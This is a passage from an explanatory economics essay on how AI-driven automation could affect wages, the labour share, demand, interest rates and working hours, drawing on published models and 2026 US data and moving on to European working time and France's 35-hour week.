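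The proof applies to workers as a group, so some could still lose a lot. It also assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. If the zone needed land or energy that AI companies were also bidding for, it might not be able to produce as much as before. Restrepo replies that AI would also expand the supply of energy and usable land, and that combined income from wages and land would still rise.

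### Higher than which wage?

In *Discussion*, a published response to Restrepo's chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) consider the gains to workers "much less assured". Their main reason is that Restrepo compares AGI with an economy that has no automation, whereas workers today already earn more because of the machines they have.

In the table based on Korinek and Suh's model, Restrepo's comparison is with the top row, where the wage is 1, and he is right that the wage never falls below 1 in any later row. But a worker in the 70 percent row, who earns 4.3, would lose about three-quarters of that by the time machines could do everything. Restrepo therefore disagrees with Korinek and Suh less than their conclusions suggest, since both results are compatible with wages that rise for a long time and then fall steeply.

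Restrepo describes how pay could fall. If AI capabilities limit automation and compute is plentiful, firms adopt each new system as soon as it works. Pay for a skill can then jump up or down when machines take over one of its tasks, and it always drops when they take over the last one. Until then, workers with that skill earn a premium because only they can do work that everything else depends on. If compute is scarce, firms automate more gradually and total wages rise throughout, though pay for particular skills still falls for periods.

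Thompson and colleagues also cite evidence that wages have fallen when automation took over the most expert parts of a job. They doubt that wages would match what workers add to output if the owners of AI companies gained overwhelming political power. Compute may also be unable to replace some work, such as professional sport, where spectators care that a human being is struggling.

Their last objection concerns how fast compute can grow. Ordinary microprocessors got 52 percent faster a year in 1994–2003 but only 4 percent faster a year in 2015–2018, although the more specialised chips that AI uses kept improving for longer. Restrepo's result that the labour share goes to zero relies on compute growing without limit, so if compute stopped growing, the labour share would stop falling.

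### Why theory does not settle the direction

In almost every economic model, full automation would raise output and lower the labour share. The wage is labour productivity multiplied by the labour share, so it could rise or fall, as Trammell argues in an essay. He shows that the outcome depends on the production function, the formula that gives output (Y) from the amounts of machines (K) and labour (L) and their productivity (A for machines, B for workers).

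Whether wages rise as fast as output depends partly on whether machines replace people perfectly or only fairly well, and partly on returns to scale. Under constant returns, doubling the number of people and machines doubles output. Under decreasing returns output rises by less, perhaps because land and minerals have not doubled, and under increasing returns it rises by more, perhaps because people can specialise further.

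The table shows what happens to the wage in Trammell's examples if people work the same hours and enough machines arrive to raise output tenfold.

| How well machines replace people | Returns to scale | Production function | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly well | Constant | Y = (√(AK) + √(BL))² | 3.2 times |
| Perfectly | Constant | Y = AK + BL | unchanged |
| Perfectly | Decreasing | Y = √(AK + BL) | one tenth |
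| Perfectly | Increasing | Y = (AK + BL)² | 3.2 times |

In none of these cases does the wage rise as much as output, and in one it falls by nine-tenths.

Trammell argues that wages need not fall even if a robot could do a worker's job for the price of a kilowatt-hour of electricity. The common view that nobody would then hire the worker at a decent wage depends on decreasing returns. That is a reasonable assumption for one industry, because many robot drivers would make driving cheap. But if robots made everything more plentiful, a kilowatt-hour would be worth a lot, and its owner would be paid well without the worker earning any less. He thinks constant returns are a fair approximation today, because natural resources receive a small share of income, but an economy with vastly more machines might run short of those resources.

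If robots can perfectly replace workers and returns to scale are constant, adding more machines doesn't change the wage, but the level of the wage depends on how much equipment it takes to make a robot. Trammell compares the arrival of robots to population growth. If a country's population doubles and its equipment doubles too, wages stay the same. If robots are expensive to build compared with the tools that people and robots use, more of the new capital goes into tools and wages rise. If robots are cheap, more of it goes into robots and wages fall.

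For this reason, Trammell rejects Korinek and Suh's calculation of where wages would settle, which he says rests on an arbitrary choice. In the table based on their model, workers use no tools, which is part of the reason their wage ends where it began.

Even with constant returns and imperfect replacement, wages can fall if capital has more than one use. Suppose investors can either give machines to workers or let the machines run on their own. As machines that run on their own become more profitable, investors move machines away from workers, who then have fewer tools and add less to output. In Trammell's example, the wage falls towards zero unless the technology that helps workers also improves quickly enough.

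Whatever happens to wages, he expects most people's income to come eventually from investments or redistribution. He also thinks full automation could reduce inequality, since governments today avoid heavy taxes partly because these discourage productive people from working, and taxes wouldn't discourage robots.

### Could automation reduce total output?

Workers might respond to falling wages by working less. Barkan (2024), in *Can an increase in productivity cause a decrease in production?*, shows that the output lost this way can exceed what the machines add, so that better machines make the country poorer for a time. In the model, as in Trammell's last example, capital can be used in an old technology that needs both machines and workers or in a new one that needs only machines. The number of machines is fixed, and workers own none of them.

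In Barkan's version, a single firm is the only employer and seller. It ignores the new technology until machines running alone become productive enough, then quickly replaces all its workers. Its profit rises, but the country's output falls. Output recovers and passes its old level only if the new technology keeps improving.

Competition between firms doesn't remove the effect. The table below uses Barkan's two technologies and the same kind of labour supply, but has competing firms pay workers what an extra hour of work adds to output. It assumes that workers initially receive half of the income and earn $20 an hour, and that they would stop working at $10. The first column gives the productivity of machines running alone, relative to the level at which firms start using them that way. Hours and output both start at 100.

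| Productivity of machines alone | Wage | Hours | Output | Output if hours stayed at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1.2 | $16.67 | 80 | 93.3 | 101.7 |
| 1.4 | $14.29 | 60 | 91.4 | 105.7 |
| 1.6 | $12.50 | 40 | 92.5 | 111.3 |
| 2 | $10 | 0 | 100 | 125 |
| 20 | no one works | 0 | 1,000 | about 1,000 |

Output falls by almost 9 percent before it recovers. When machines running alone become 40 percent more productive, the gain from using them is still small, but two-fifths of the work has already disappeared. In the last row, output has risen tenfold and people work no hours. This differs from the leisure Keynes had in mind because the workers have no wages and no share in the machines.

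Output falls only if workers cut their hours when wages fall. The last column shows no fall when people keep working the same hours. But over the long run, people have worked less as wages rose. If hours instead rose as wages fell, with a ν of 0.2, workers whose pay halved would work about 15 percent more, and output in the row where nobody works would be 129 instead of 100. Barkan's assumption is more plausible for people who have other income, such as a pension, benefits or a partner's wage, and for whom commuting to a badly paid job isn't worthwhile.

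The result also depends on the number of machines staying fixed. In the worst row, the country would need only about 12 percent more machines to bring output back to 100, and machines have become 40 percent more profitable, so investors have a reason to build more. Barkan defends the assumption for cases where technology changes much faster than people can build up capital.

If workers owned the machines, their incomes would rise as their wages fell, and both changes would encourage them to work less. Output could then fall even further, but people would be giving it up for free time they wanted. Barkan says the model is too simple to describe a real economy and presents it as a counterexample to the belief that higher productivity always raises output. The counterexample works, but only under narrow conditions.

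### Different workers, different wages

Averages can hide large differences between workers. Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, divide workers into three groups. AI can replace workers in the first group, such as customer service staff and routine programmers. Workers in the second, such as machine learning engineers, build AI. Workers in the third, including nurses and teachers, neither build AI nor can be replaced by it.

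As AI becomes more productive, its falling price pushes down the wages of the people it can replace, in absolute terms. Wages of nurses and teachers rise in line with output. Engineers' wages rise faster than output, because AI companies and other employers compete for them. The ratio of engineers' wages to those of replaceable workers depends only on how productive AI is, not on how many people are in each group, so retraining some customer service staff as engineers would help those who moved but wouldn't change the ratio.

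Jackson and Kanik hold total hours fixed while output rises, as in the last column of the Barkan table. Their competitive version has no machine owners, so all income goes to workers and the labour share is always 100 percent. Yet some workers become poorer, so a stable labour share would not show that automation was harmless. The share can also fall without anyone's pay dropping.

Because total output rises, a government could in principle tax the winners and leave every worker better off. Jackson and Kanik calculate that the tax needed to protect replaceable workers' old standard of living first rises and then falls, because as the economy grows richer, maintaining that standard takes a smaller share of the engineers' wages. A tax that shares the gains equally has to keep rising.

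### The American labour share in 2026

In the third quarter of 2026, American employees received 49.6 percent of gross domestic income, the total that people and firms earn from production. *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (International Business Times, 2026) reports this figure from Commerce Department data and adds that 2026 is on track to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which employees' share is below half.

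A second official measure of labor's share, which covers businesses outside farming, was 53.0 percent in the same quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). It is higher than the first measure partly because it counts some of what self-employed people earn as pay. It also leaves out the rent that homeowners notionally pay themselves, which counts as income in the national accounts but involves almost no employment.

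In these businesses, output per hour rose by 2.1 percent over the year and real hourly pay by 1.0 percent. Real pay therefore grew about half as fast as productivity, though part of the gap may exist because the two figures use different price indexes.

Most of the fall in the labour share happened long before today's AI systems existed. In US non-farm businesses, the share peaked at 66.2 percent in late 1960 and has mostly been between 54 and 57 percent since 2010 (Phillips, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, 2026). Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve dates the start of the decline to 2001 (EconoTimes, *US labor share of national income falls to record low*, 2026). AI could have contributed to the last few points of the fall at most.

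Other causes could explain those points. Phillips reports that workers' bargaining position has weakened markedly over the past five years. Profits have also been growing unusually fast, by $384 billion in the second quarter and $206 billion in the third, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Some of that growth may come from the data-centre boom, which can raise chip makers' profits without replacing any workers. Gross income also includes what firms spend to replace worn-out equipment. If they buy more computers, which wear out or become obsolete quickly, the labour share falls even if owners are no better off.

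Small changes between quarters mean little. Barr cited 52.8 percent for the second quarter, but after a revision of the national accounts, the Bureau of Labor Statistics now calls the third quarter's 53.0 percent the lowest on record.

The long-run record is a better guide to a tenfold gain. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that productivity has grown by 2.2 percent a year since 1947, or about 5.6-fold in total. Over that period the labour share fell from the 60 to 65 percent that Barr gives for the postwar decades to 53 percent. Hourly pay, measured against the prices firms charge, therefore rose between 4.6-fold and fivefold. If the labour share fell at the same rate relative to productivity during a tenfold gain, wages would rise about eightfold.

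That estimate assumes that AI would affect pay the way earlier machines did. Since 2019, American productivity has grown at the same 2.2 percent a year, faster than the 1.5 percent of the previous twelve years but far slower than in Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios. It isn't yet possible to tell from the national figures whether this is an early stage of large-scale automation or the continuation of an old trend. Figures by industry would be better evidence, because if large-scale automation has begun, the labour share should have fallen most where firms use AI most.

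## Would anyone buy the extra output?

On the island with the self-running ovens, the owners get 900 of every 1,000 loaves. They can't eat that many, and the bakers can afford no more bread than before, so who would buy the rest?

The basic reply is that output and income are two sides of the same thing. Whatever a buyer pays for a loaf goes to somebody as wages, profit, interest or rent, so the income from selling 1,000 loaves is always enough to buy 1,000 loaves. The owners don't have to eat their share. They could pay people to build a theatre or a second bakery, or lend the money to someone who wants a house. In an economy with no government or foreign trade,

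output = income = consumption + investment

where investment means new machines, buildings and software rather than the purchase of shares. Income that people don't spend on consumption can pay for investment. On this view, the fear that nobody will buy the goods resembles the lump-of-labour fallacy, because it holds spending fixed while output grows.

### When saving finds no investment

The equation describes what firms have produced and sold, but it doesn't guarantee that they will produce all they could. Suppose firms could produce goods worth 1,000, but at that level of income people would save 500 and firms would want to invest only 300. Goods worth 200 would go unsold. Firms would then cut production and lay people off. Incomes would fall and people would save less, until saving matched the 300 of investment and the equation held again at a lower output.

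Interest rates normally keep extra output from going unsold. When people want to save more than firms want to borrow, the interest rate tends to fall, which makes new machines cheaper to finance and saving less rewarding. Central banks help by cutting their own rates. But they can't cut much below zero (the zero lower bound), because savers can hold cash instead, which pays no interest. Lower prices could also help sell the goods, but firms change many prices only occasionally and employers rarely cut pay.

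How much demand weakens depends on who receives the income, because workers usually spend more of each extra dollar than owners do. The part spent is called the marginal propensity to consume. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, the economist Alex Imas assumes it is 90 cents for workers and 20 cents for owners.

If a country has an output of 100, of which workers receive 60 and owners 40, then by his figures workers spend 54 of their income and owners spend 8. Another 38 of spending doesn't depend on this year's income. Total spending is 100, so all the output is sold.

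Automation then moves 10 units of income from workers to owners. Workers spend 9 less and owners spend 2 more, so sales fall by 7. Firms produce 7 less, incomes fall by 7, and people cut their spending by another 3.85. After many such rounds, output settles at about 84. If somebody had spent an extra 7 on new machines at the start, output would have stayed at 100.

It is hard to say how little owners spend. Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, calculates that a dollar added to the value of AI-related assets raises consumption by about 1.6 cents. If the dollar earns 5 or 6 cents a year, its owner is spending about three-tenths of the return. American lottery winners, most of whom were not rich before they won, spent about twice that share of their extra income.

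### An AI slump and an AI boom

Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, build this mechanism into a model of the whole economy. Nine-tenths of households are workers, who spend everything they earn. The other tenth are capitalists, who own all the machines and value wealth for its own sake, so they save a larger share as they get richer. Machines do 40 percent of the tasks, and spending is the same on every task, so 40 percent of output is capital income. AI then lets machines do 43 percent of the tasks. Fornaro and Wolf choose numbers, which they call highly speculative, that would eventually let the economy produce 10 percent more.

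Suppose the central bank keeps the real interest rate (the rate after subtracting inflation) unchanged. Workers spend their whole income, so every dollar of wages comes back to firms as sales. Capital income therefore has to match what capitalists spend on consumption and machines, which stays at 40 when the interest rate doesn't change. But capital income is now 43 percent of output instead of 40 percent, so output falls from 100 to 40/0.43, or about 93.

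| | Before | Real interest rate held fixed | Full employment maintained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 93 | 110 |
| Labour share | 60 percent | 57 percent | 57 percent |
| Workers' income | 60 | 53 | 63 |
| Capital income | 40 | 40 | 47 |

In the slump, employment ends up about 13 percent below the level workers want. Firms also don't expect to sell more, so they build no more machines than before, and the country loses much of the extra capacity automation could have brought.

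Each firm has a reason to automate because it keeps the whole saving on its own wage bill, while the lost spending falls mostly on other firms. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) finds that firms automate too much, and that the problem shrinks but remains if owners spend part of their profits in the same market.

The calculation of 93 doesn't depend on the size of the productivity gain. If productivity rose tenfold and capital's share rose by only three points, output would still fall to 93, and a small fraction of the workforce could produce it. This mostly shows how unrealistic it is to assume that a central bank would do nothing during a gain of that size.

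If the central bank instead sets interest rates to keep everyone employed, the slump becomes a boom. Firms invest heavily in machines, and output climbs towards 110. Workers still lose at first, because their share of income falls straight away while the machines take years to build. In the long run they earn about 63 (57 percent of 110), up from 60 (60 percent of 100).

Fornaro and Wolf see two difficulties with this policy. The first is inflation. Automation reduces the number of tasks that need people, so the real wage has to fall for a while to keep everyone employed. Employers rarely cut pay, so the real wage falls only if prices rise. If the central bank refuses to allow any extra inflation, the result is unemployment. Brault, Haghighi and Yang (2026) reach a similar result in *Monetary Policy in an AI-Driven Two-Speed Economy*. They also find that demand for labour falls at first even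 when AI makes people more productive in the tasks they already do.

The other difficulty comes after the investment boom. The natural interest rate, which is the real rate that keeps everyone employed, rises during the boom. Once firms have built the machines, it falls below where it started, because workers receive a smaller share of income and consume less. If it falls below zero, the central bank can't cut its own rate far enough to match, and the slump returns. As evidence that the natural rate is linked to workers' share of income, Fornaro and Wolf cite Cho and Williams, who found that the two tend to move together.

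Their remedy is to subsidise employment, or cut taxes on it, and pay for this by taxing capitalists. The subsidy or tax cut lowers firms' costs, which holds prices down, and gives workers more to spend.

Fornaro and Wolf are not forecasting a slump, and they concede that they take a pessimistic view of AI. If people expected AI to speed up growth for decades, firms would invest more and capitalists would consume more. In an earlier paper, *Monetary Policy in the Age of Automation* (2021), they also argued that weak demand might lead firms to invest and automate less, in which case the damage would be lower productivity and wages rather than unemployment.

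### Could output shrink for good?

Imas considers a more extreme version, in which machines take over nearly all work. He imagines an island where 100 workers catch fish and pick coconuts for 10 owners, who each eat 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day and want no more. When someone automates fishing, the workers move to the coconut groves, and they may end up better off because fish is cheap. When someone automates the groves as well, the workers have no income. The machines could produce 10,000 fish and coconuts a day, but the owners want only 200, so the machines sit mostly idle.

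His numerical example starts with the country whose output was 100. AI cuts the labour share from 60 percent to 5 percent. Prices fall by 30 percent, but people already have most of what they want, so the spending that doesn't depend on income rises only from 38 to 40. Output falls to about 52. In a version where firms also cut investment because they expect weak sales, output falls to about 37.

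The result depends heavily on the assumption that cheaper goods hardly tempt anyone to buy more. With the same propensities to consume, the labour share below which output shrinks is:

| Spending that doesn't depend on income (38 before) | Output shrinks if the labour share falls below |
|---|---|
| 38 | 60 percent |
| 40 | 57 percent |
| 57 | 33 percent |
| 76 | 6 percent |
| more than 80 | never |

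If people bought almost nothing extra, a three-point fall in the labour share would be enough to shrink the economy. If their spending a little more than doubled, the economy wouldn't shrink even if wages disappeared completely. The lower rows are more consistent with history, since people who became several times richer over the past century kept buying more.

Imas thinks weak demand probably won't make output fall. He thinks automation will be gradual and people will keep finding new things to want, such as AI companions or treatments that extend life. The owners' savings could then pay for developing those products. He also expects governments to step in before output falls, perhaps with a national investment fund that pays everyone a dividend. But he thinks weak demand could slow growth, and he warns that output could keep growing while many people who had lost their wages became much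 worse off.

Imas also describes a model by Seth Benzell and colleagues in which output falls for nearly the opposite reason. In the model, young people's savings from their wages pay for the country's machines. When software replaces programmers, wages fall, the young save less, and the country gradually runs short of machines. In one simulation, national income first rises by 7.8 percent and then drops to 4.2 percent below its starting point. With a much higher saving rate, people are permanently better off. So automation could lead to too much saving if the gains go to rich people who hoard them, or too little if they go to older people who spend them.

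### When layoffs shrink the local market

A town can suffer from weak demand even when the country does not. *The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026) models a region full of service businesses, such as law offices and design studios, that all use AI. Each firm can keep a team of specialists working with the AI or let the AI do most of the work. A team costs the same in good months and bad, but clients pay more for its work. An automated firm pays an AI company for each job, and that money leaves the region.

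The following numbers are made up to fit the model. Suppose a full team costs $100,000 a year, and each firm sells $220,000 of services to clients from elsewhere. Workers spend half their pay on local services, so if every firm keeps its team, each one sells another $50,000. AI fees take 10 cents of each dollar of sales at a firm with a team and 50 cents at a firm without one. A firm's yearly profit is then:

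| | Other firms keep their teams | Other firms automate |
|---|---|---|
| This firm keeps its team | $143,000 | $98,000 |
| This firm automates | $135,000 | $110,000 |

A firm does better by doing what the others do. No firm gains by automating while the others keep their teams. Once all have automated, a firm that rebuilds its team alone loses $12,000, though each would earn $33,000 more if they all rebuilt together. Because firms reorganise at different times, each has to guess what the others will do. If they expect layoffs to shrink the market, they automate, and their own layoffs shrink it.

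Better AI can make all of these firms poorer. Suppose the fees of an automated firm fall from 50 cents to 45 cents per dollar of sales. A firm now earns more by automating even if all the others keep their teams, $148,500 instead of $143,000. But once all the firms have automated, each earns only $121,000.

Banerjee and Wang find that this trap is less likely, but still possible, if wages are flexible or if laid-off workers find new jobs and keep spending in the region. Local ownership of the firms doesn't remove the trap, because the AI fees still leave the region. Their solution is for automated firms to pay firms that keep their teams, much as carmakers in California buy credits from one another when they sell too few electric cars. The payments would stop once all the teams were back.

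The model describes a region, and applying it to the whole world would be misleading. Money that leaves a town in Ohio for an AI company in San Francisco is still somebody's income, and a national central bank can respond if total spending falls. In the model, quality-adjusted local prices also don't fall when firms automate. After a tenfold gain they probably would, leaving customers with money to spend on other things.

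### Why interest rates may rise first

Weak demand would push interest rates down, but they can rise if people expect a large productivity gain. Someone who expects to be much richer in ten years would like to spend some of that money today. One person can do this by borrowing, but not everyone can at once, because the extra goods don't exist yet. Interest rates therefore have to rise until enough people are willing to wait.

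Economists often use this approximation:

real interest rate = impatience + σ × growth rate of consumption

Here σ is the consumption curvature, or how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With σ at 1.75, the figure that gave a 25-hour week, consumption growth of 2 percent a year adds 3.5 percentage points to the interest rate. If wages rose tenfold over thirty years and people cut their hours accordingly, consumption would grow by about 6 percent a year, which would add almost 11 points to the rate.

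Ten-year US government bonds yielded 2.91 percent above inflation on 2 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026). That seems too low for investors to be expecting most people's consumption to grow sixfold in thirty years, though they may still expect large gains that go mainly to a few owners. The formula is also crude. It gives a yield above 2.91 percent even for ordinary growth, and people who fear that AI will take their jobs have a reason to save more, which would push yields down.

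Building the machines raises interest rates too. Data centres use up steel, chips, electricity and construction workers years before they make anyone more productive.

### Investment and interest rates in 2026

So far, the United States looks more like the early boom in Fornaro and Wolf's model than the slump. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, estimates that AI investment accounted for about 65 percent of American growth over three quarters (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anyone forecasting 2027 is forecasting data centers*). Slok adds that the true figure is probably somewhat smaller, because some of the chips and equipment are imported.

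Five companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) spent $200 billion on capital projects in 2024, and forecasters expect them to spend almost $1 trillion a year by 2027. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) compares this spending with total private investment of about $5.5 trillion. But private investment as a share of the economy has been roughly flat since 2018, mainly because people are building fewer homes. *Artificial intelligence structural shifts and monetary policy* (Brainard, 2025) explains how AI firms' demand for capital can reduce other investment by making borrowing more expensive for everyone else. In 2026 AI investment seems to be replacing other investment as much as adding to it.

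The US Federal Reserve raised its main interest rate in September for the first time in three years, to between 3.75 and 4 percent. Nearly all its officials expected another rise in December, according to ABC News' *Fed minutes* (2026). Core inflation, which leaves out food and energy, was about 3.5 percent a year, above the 2 percent target. Most officials blamed energy prices, but many also said that demand from the AI build-out was straining supply and raising the prices of technology goods. Alberto Musalem, head of the St. Louis Fed, said in *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality of Monetary Policy Today?* that the demand from AI is real, but the evidence of a lasting rise in productivity growth is inconclusive.

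Economists disagree about how much AI has contributed to the rise in long-term interest rates. The Fed's chairman, Kevin Warsh, attributed the rise to expected growth, AI firms' demand for capital and geopolitics, according to EY's *FOMC Meeting, September 15-16* (2026). Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, blames government deficits. When AI shares fell in early November, partly over fears of tighter rules on data centres, long-term rates hardly moved, though they should have dropped if AI borrowing had been holding them up. But during a similar scare in October, the ten-year rate fell 0.09 percentage points in one day despite two bad inflation reports, according to Yardeni's *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields* (2026). A few days of trading can't settle the question. The evidence is better that AI firms themselves are paying more to borrow. By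 July, the extra interest that investors demand from the largest data-centre companies had risen relative to that for other safe corporate borrowers, according to Federal Reserve minutes (2026).

A policy rate near 4 percent leaves the Fed plenty of room to cut if demand weakens, so the zero lower bound isn't an immediate problem. It could become one if the building boom ended while the labour share kept falling. In November, voters in 44 places passed measures restricting data centres, which could end the boom sooner.

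The boom also shows that firms can sell all their output without households consuming much more. A dollar spent on a data centre creates as much demand as a dollar spent on haircuts, but households don't consume data centres. They benefit later, if the investment pays off and the returns reach them.

### Working less without choosing to

A demand slump and a long-run taste for leisure can reduce total national working hours by the same amount. With the ν of 0.2 from the long-run trends, a doubling of wages would lead people to cut their hours by about 13 percent and still consume 74 percent more than before. In Fornaro and Wolf's slump, employment also ends up about 13 percent lower, but workers' income falls by about 12 percent.

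In a slump, workers want more hours at the going wage than employers offer. Firms also tend to lay some people off rather than shorten everyone's week, so the lost hours fall unevenly. A slump is therefore one way to get Tabarrok's 40 percent unemployment instead of his three-day week.

Lower interest rates or more government spending can bring back hours that people lost in a slump. If people had chosen to work less, the same policies would mainly raise wages and prices, as employers competed for hours that few people wanted to work.

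Involuntary unemployment can also rise without a slump. Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, said in February that AI might displace workers during a productivity boom, and that policies to raise demand might then cause inflation without getting those workers back into jobs. She suggested that education and workforce policy might suit the problem better, according to investingLive's *AI could trigger most significant reorganization of work in generations*.

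A slump doesn't have to be permanent, because wages and prices eventually adjust and governments can act sooner. It can still do lasting damage, because firms that expect weak sales build fewer machines, which leaves workers less productive afterwards. Once demand recovers, working hours again depend on what people want and what their employers will agree to.

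## Who decides how long people work?

The worker who cut her week to 25 hours after a tenfold raise could choose her own hours. Most employees can't, because a job usually comes with fixed hours. Someone who wants shorter hours has to persuade her employer, find another job or stop working. So employers, unions, lawmakers and colleagues all affect how working time changes when productivity rises.

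### Why jobs come with set hours

Employers have to pay to recruit and train each employee, however little she works. Hunt (1998), in *Hours Reductions as Work-Sharing*, explains that these fixed costs make employers prefer longer hours, which spread the cost over more work. Shorter hours can also benefit employers, for example because tired people work less well or because a factory might be able to add another shift.

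Imagine an office with 100 employees who each work 40 hours a week, including three hours of training, meetings and handovers. That leaves 3,700 hours of productive work a week. Suppose AI speeds up the productive work but not the other three hours, and the office produces as much as before.

| Productive work becomes | If all 100 people stay | If the office keeps only full-time staff |
|---|---|---|
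| 25 percent more productive | 32.6 hours each, 3,260 paid hours | 80 people, 3,200 paid hours |
| 10 times as productive | 6.7 hours each, 670 paid hours | 10 people, 400 paid hours |

After the small gain, sharing the work among all staff requires 2 percent more paid hours than employing fewer people full time. After the tenfold gain, it requires two-thirds more, and a four-hour week would leave each person one hour for work outside meetings. The increase in paid hours would be smaller if AI also shortened the meetings.

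Colleagues also need to be at work at the same time, so a team that halves its hours has to agree on which hours to keep. If two people both cut a 40-hour week to 20 hours, and each picks those hours at random from the original 40, they will overlap for only 10 hours on average.

Long hours can also show commitment. Suppose two lawyers are competing for one promotion, and their bosses judge commitment by who stays late. If both work 50 hours a week, either can get ahead by working 55. The other then does the same, leaving both with the same chance of promotion but less free time. Both would gain if the office closed at six, but neither wants to be the only one to go home early. In Schawbel's 2018 survey, 49 percent of American employees said they regularly worked overtime, and he thinks some were "managing appearances".

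These causes of long hours call for different policies. If fixed costs are high, a law that shortens the week wastes some work. If people stay late only because others do, a common limit could make nearly everyone better off.

Many Europeans seem to work roughly the hours they want. A European Central Bank report covered by Euronews (2025) found that most part-time workers chose part-time work and that about 10 percent of all workers wanted more hours. Astinova, Duval and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting the Decline in Average Hours Worked in Europe*, found that hours fell mostly within groups of workers, rather than because more people moved into jobs with short hours. Actual hours have fallen in line with the hours people say they want, and the economists think rising income and wealth are probably the main cause. Fixed schedules may therefore delay the move to shorter hours as incomes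 rise more than they prevent it.

### Why Europeans work less than Americans

JILPT's *Average annual hours actually worked per person in employment* (2026) gives figures from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries:

| Hours a year per worker | 1985 | 2000 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,882 | 1,880 | 1,796 |
| France | 1,654 | 1,542 | 1,491 |
| Germany | 1,666 | 1,465 | 1,331 |

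The OECD compiles these figures to track each country over time, and its methods differ between countries, so the gaps between countries are only approximate. In *Hours Worked in Europe and the United States*, Bick, Brüggemann and Fuchs-Schündeln (2019) adjusted survey data to count hours the same way in each country. They found that people in 18 European countries worked 14 percent fewer hours per person than Americans.

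In the early 1970s, the French and Germans worked slightly more than Americans. Prescott (2004), in *Why Do Americans Work So Much More Than Europeans?*, attributes the change almost entirely to taxes. His formula for hours worked, as a share of the roughly 100 hours a week that people could work, is:

labour share / (labour share + α × consumption share / (1 − τ))

The consumption share is the part of output that people consume. α (alpha), which he sets at 1.54, measures how much they value free time, and τ (tau) is the fraction of any extra pay that goes in taxes on income and spending. For the United States in the mid-1990s, the formula gives 0.68 / (0.68 + 1.54 × 0.81 / 0.6), or 24.6 hours a week per person of working age, including people without jobs.

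The wage doesn't appear in the formula because Prescott uses tastes with an hours parameter (ν) of 0, so a tenfold raise would leave hours unchanged. Taxes matter because he assumes governments return nearly all the revenue to households as payments or services. People are then about as rich as before but earn less for each extra hour, much like the worker who received her gain as a dividend.

| | Tax on extra pay, 1970–74 | Weekly hours, actual and predicted | Tax on extra pay, 1993–96 | Weekly hours, actual and predicted |
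|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 40 percent | 23.5 and 26.4 | 40 percent | 25.9 and 24.6 |
| Germany | 52 percent | 24.6 and 24.6 | 59 percent | 19.3 and 19.5 |
| France | 49 percent | 24.4 and 25.4 | 59 percent | 17.5 and 19.5 |
| Italy | 41 percent | 19.2 and 28.3 | 64 percent | 16.5 and 18.8 |

The formula fits Germany remarkably well, but taxes alone account for only about three-fifths of the predicted fall in hours. The rest comes from a rise in the share of output that Germans consumed. The formula also predicts that American hours would fall, but they rose by 10 percent. Prescott notes that married women did all the extra work, and suggests that tax reforms in the 1980s made it more worthwhile for a couple to have two earners.

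In *Work and Leisure in the United States and Europe*, Alesina, Glaeser and Sacerdote (2006) argue that unions and regulation do more than taxes to explain why Europeans work fewer hours than Americans. They say taxes could explain the gap only if people responded to them far more strongly than most studies within countries find. When European economies ran into trouble in the 1970s and 1980s, unions demanded shorter hours to save jobs, often for the same weekly pay.

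Their evidence is strongest for holidays. Employed Americans worked 46.2 weeks a year, while employed people in France and Germany worked about 40.5. American law guarantees no paid holiday, while French law guaranteed 25 days and German unions had negotiated about 29. They estimate that legal holidays explain 80 percent of the transatlantic gap in weeks worked and 30 percent of the gap in total hours. When they followed countries over time and controlled for unions or regulation, the link between taxes and hours disappeared.

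That doesn't prove the laws caused the difference, because voters who want long holidays may elect governments that require them. Countries with high taxes also tend to have strong unions, and Alesina and colleagues concede that comparing countries at one moment can't separate the effects of the two. If Prescott is right, a government that taxed much of a tenfold gain and paid it out as a dividend would shorten the working week without meaning to. If Alesina and colleagues are right, unions and lawmakers would have more influence over the length of the week.

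Alesina and colleagues also ask whether the rules benefit people by giving friends and families time off together. They find that people seem slightly happier in places with more legally required holiday, but warn that this evidence is far from enough to justify a policy.

### France's 35-hour week

In 1998, with unemployment around 12 percent, the French government announced that the standard week would fall from 39 to 35 hours without a cut in pay. The rule took effect in 2000 for firms with at least 20 workers and in 2002 for smaller ones. The government hoped that firms would hire people to fill the missing hours.

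Paying the same for 35 hours as for 39 makes each hour 11.4 percent more expensive. According to Askenazy (2013), in *Working time regulation in France from 1996 to 2012*, the government's advisers planned for higher productivity per hour to offset a third of this increase and payroll tax cuts to offset another three percentage points. Wage freezes and lower pay for new staff would cover most of the rest.

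In practice, the average private-sector week fell by about two hours instead of four. Some firms stopped counting breaks as work. Also, overtime pay started at 35 hours, so people could still work longer.

Economists disagreed for years about the reform's effect on jobs. Askenazy reports an estimate that it created 300,000 to 350,000 jobs between 1998 and 2002, mostly at firms that cut hours early in return for subsidies. Estevão and Sá (2008) compared workers in large and small firms and found no change in total employment, though more people moved between jobs. Askenazy objects that they assumed all large firms and no small firms had switched to shorter hours, when each group included some firms that had switched and some that hadn't.

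The best evidence comes from *The Effects of a Shorter Workweek on Employment, Output, and Productivity* (Carry, Montialoux and colleagues, 2026). The paper uses official records to compare firms that had 22 to 48 employees before the reform with firms that had 10 to 18, which didn't have to cut hours until 2002. It also separates the effects of the shorter week from those of the tax cuts. Firms with many full-time workers were more exposed to the shorter week, and firms with many low-paid workers were more exposed to the tax cuts.

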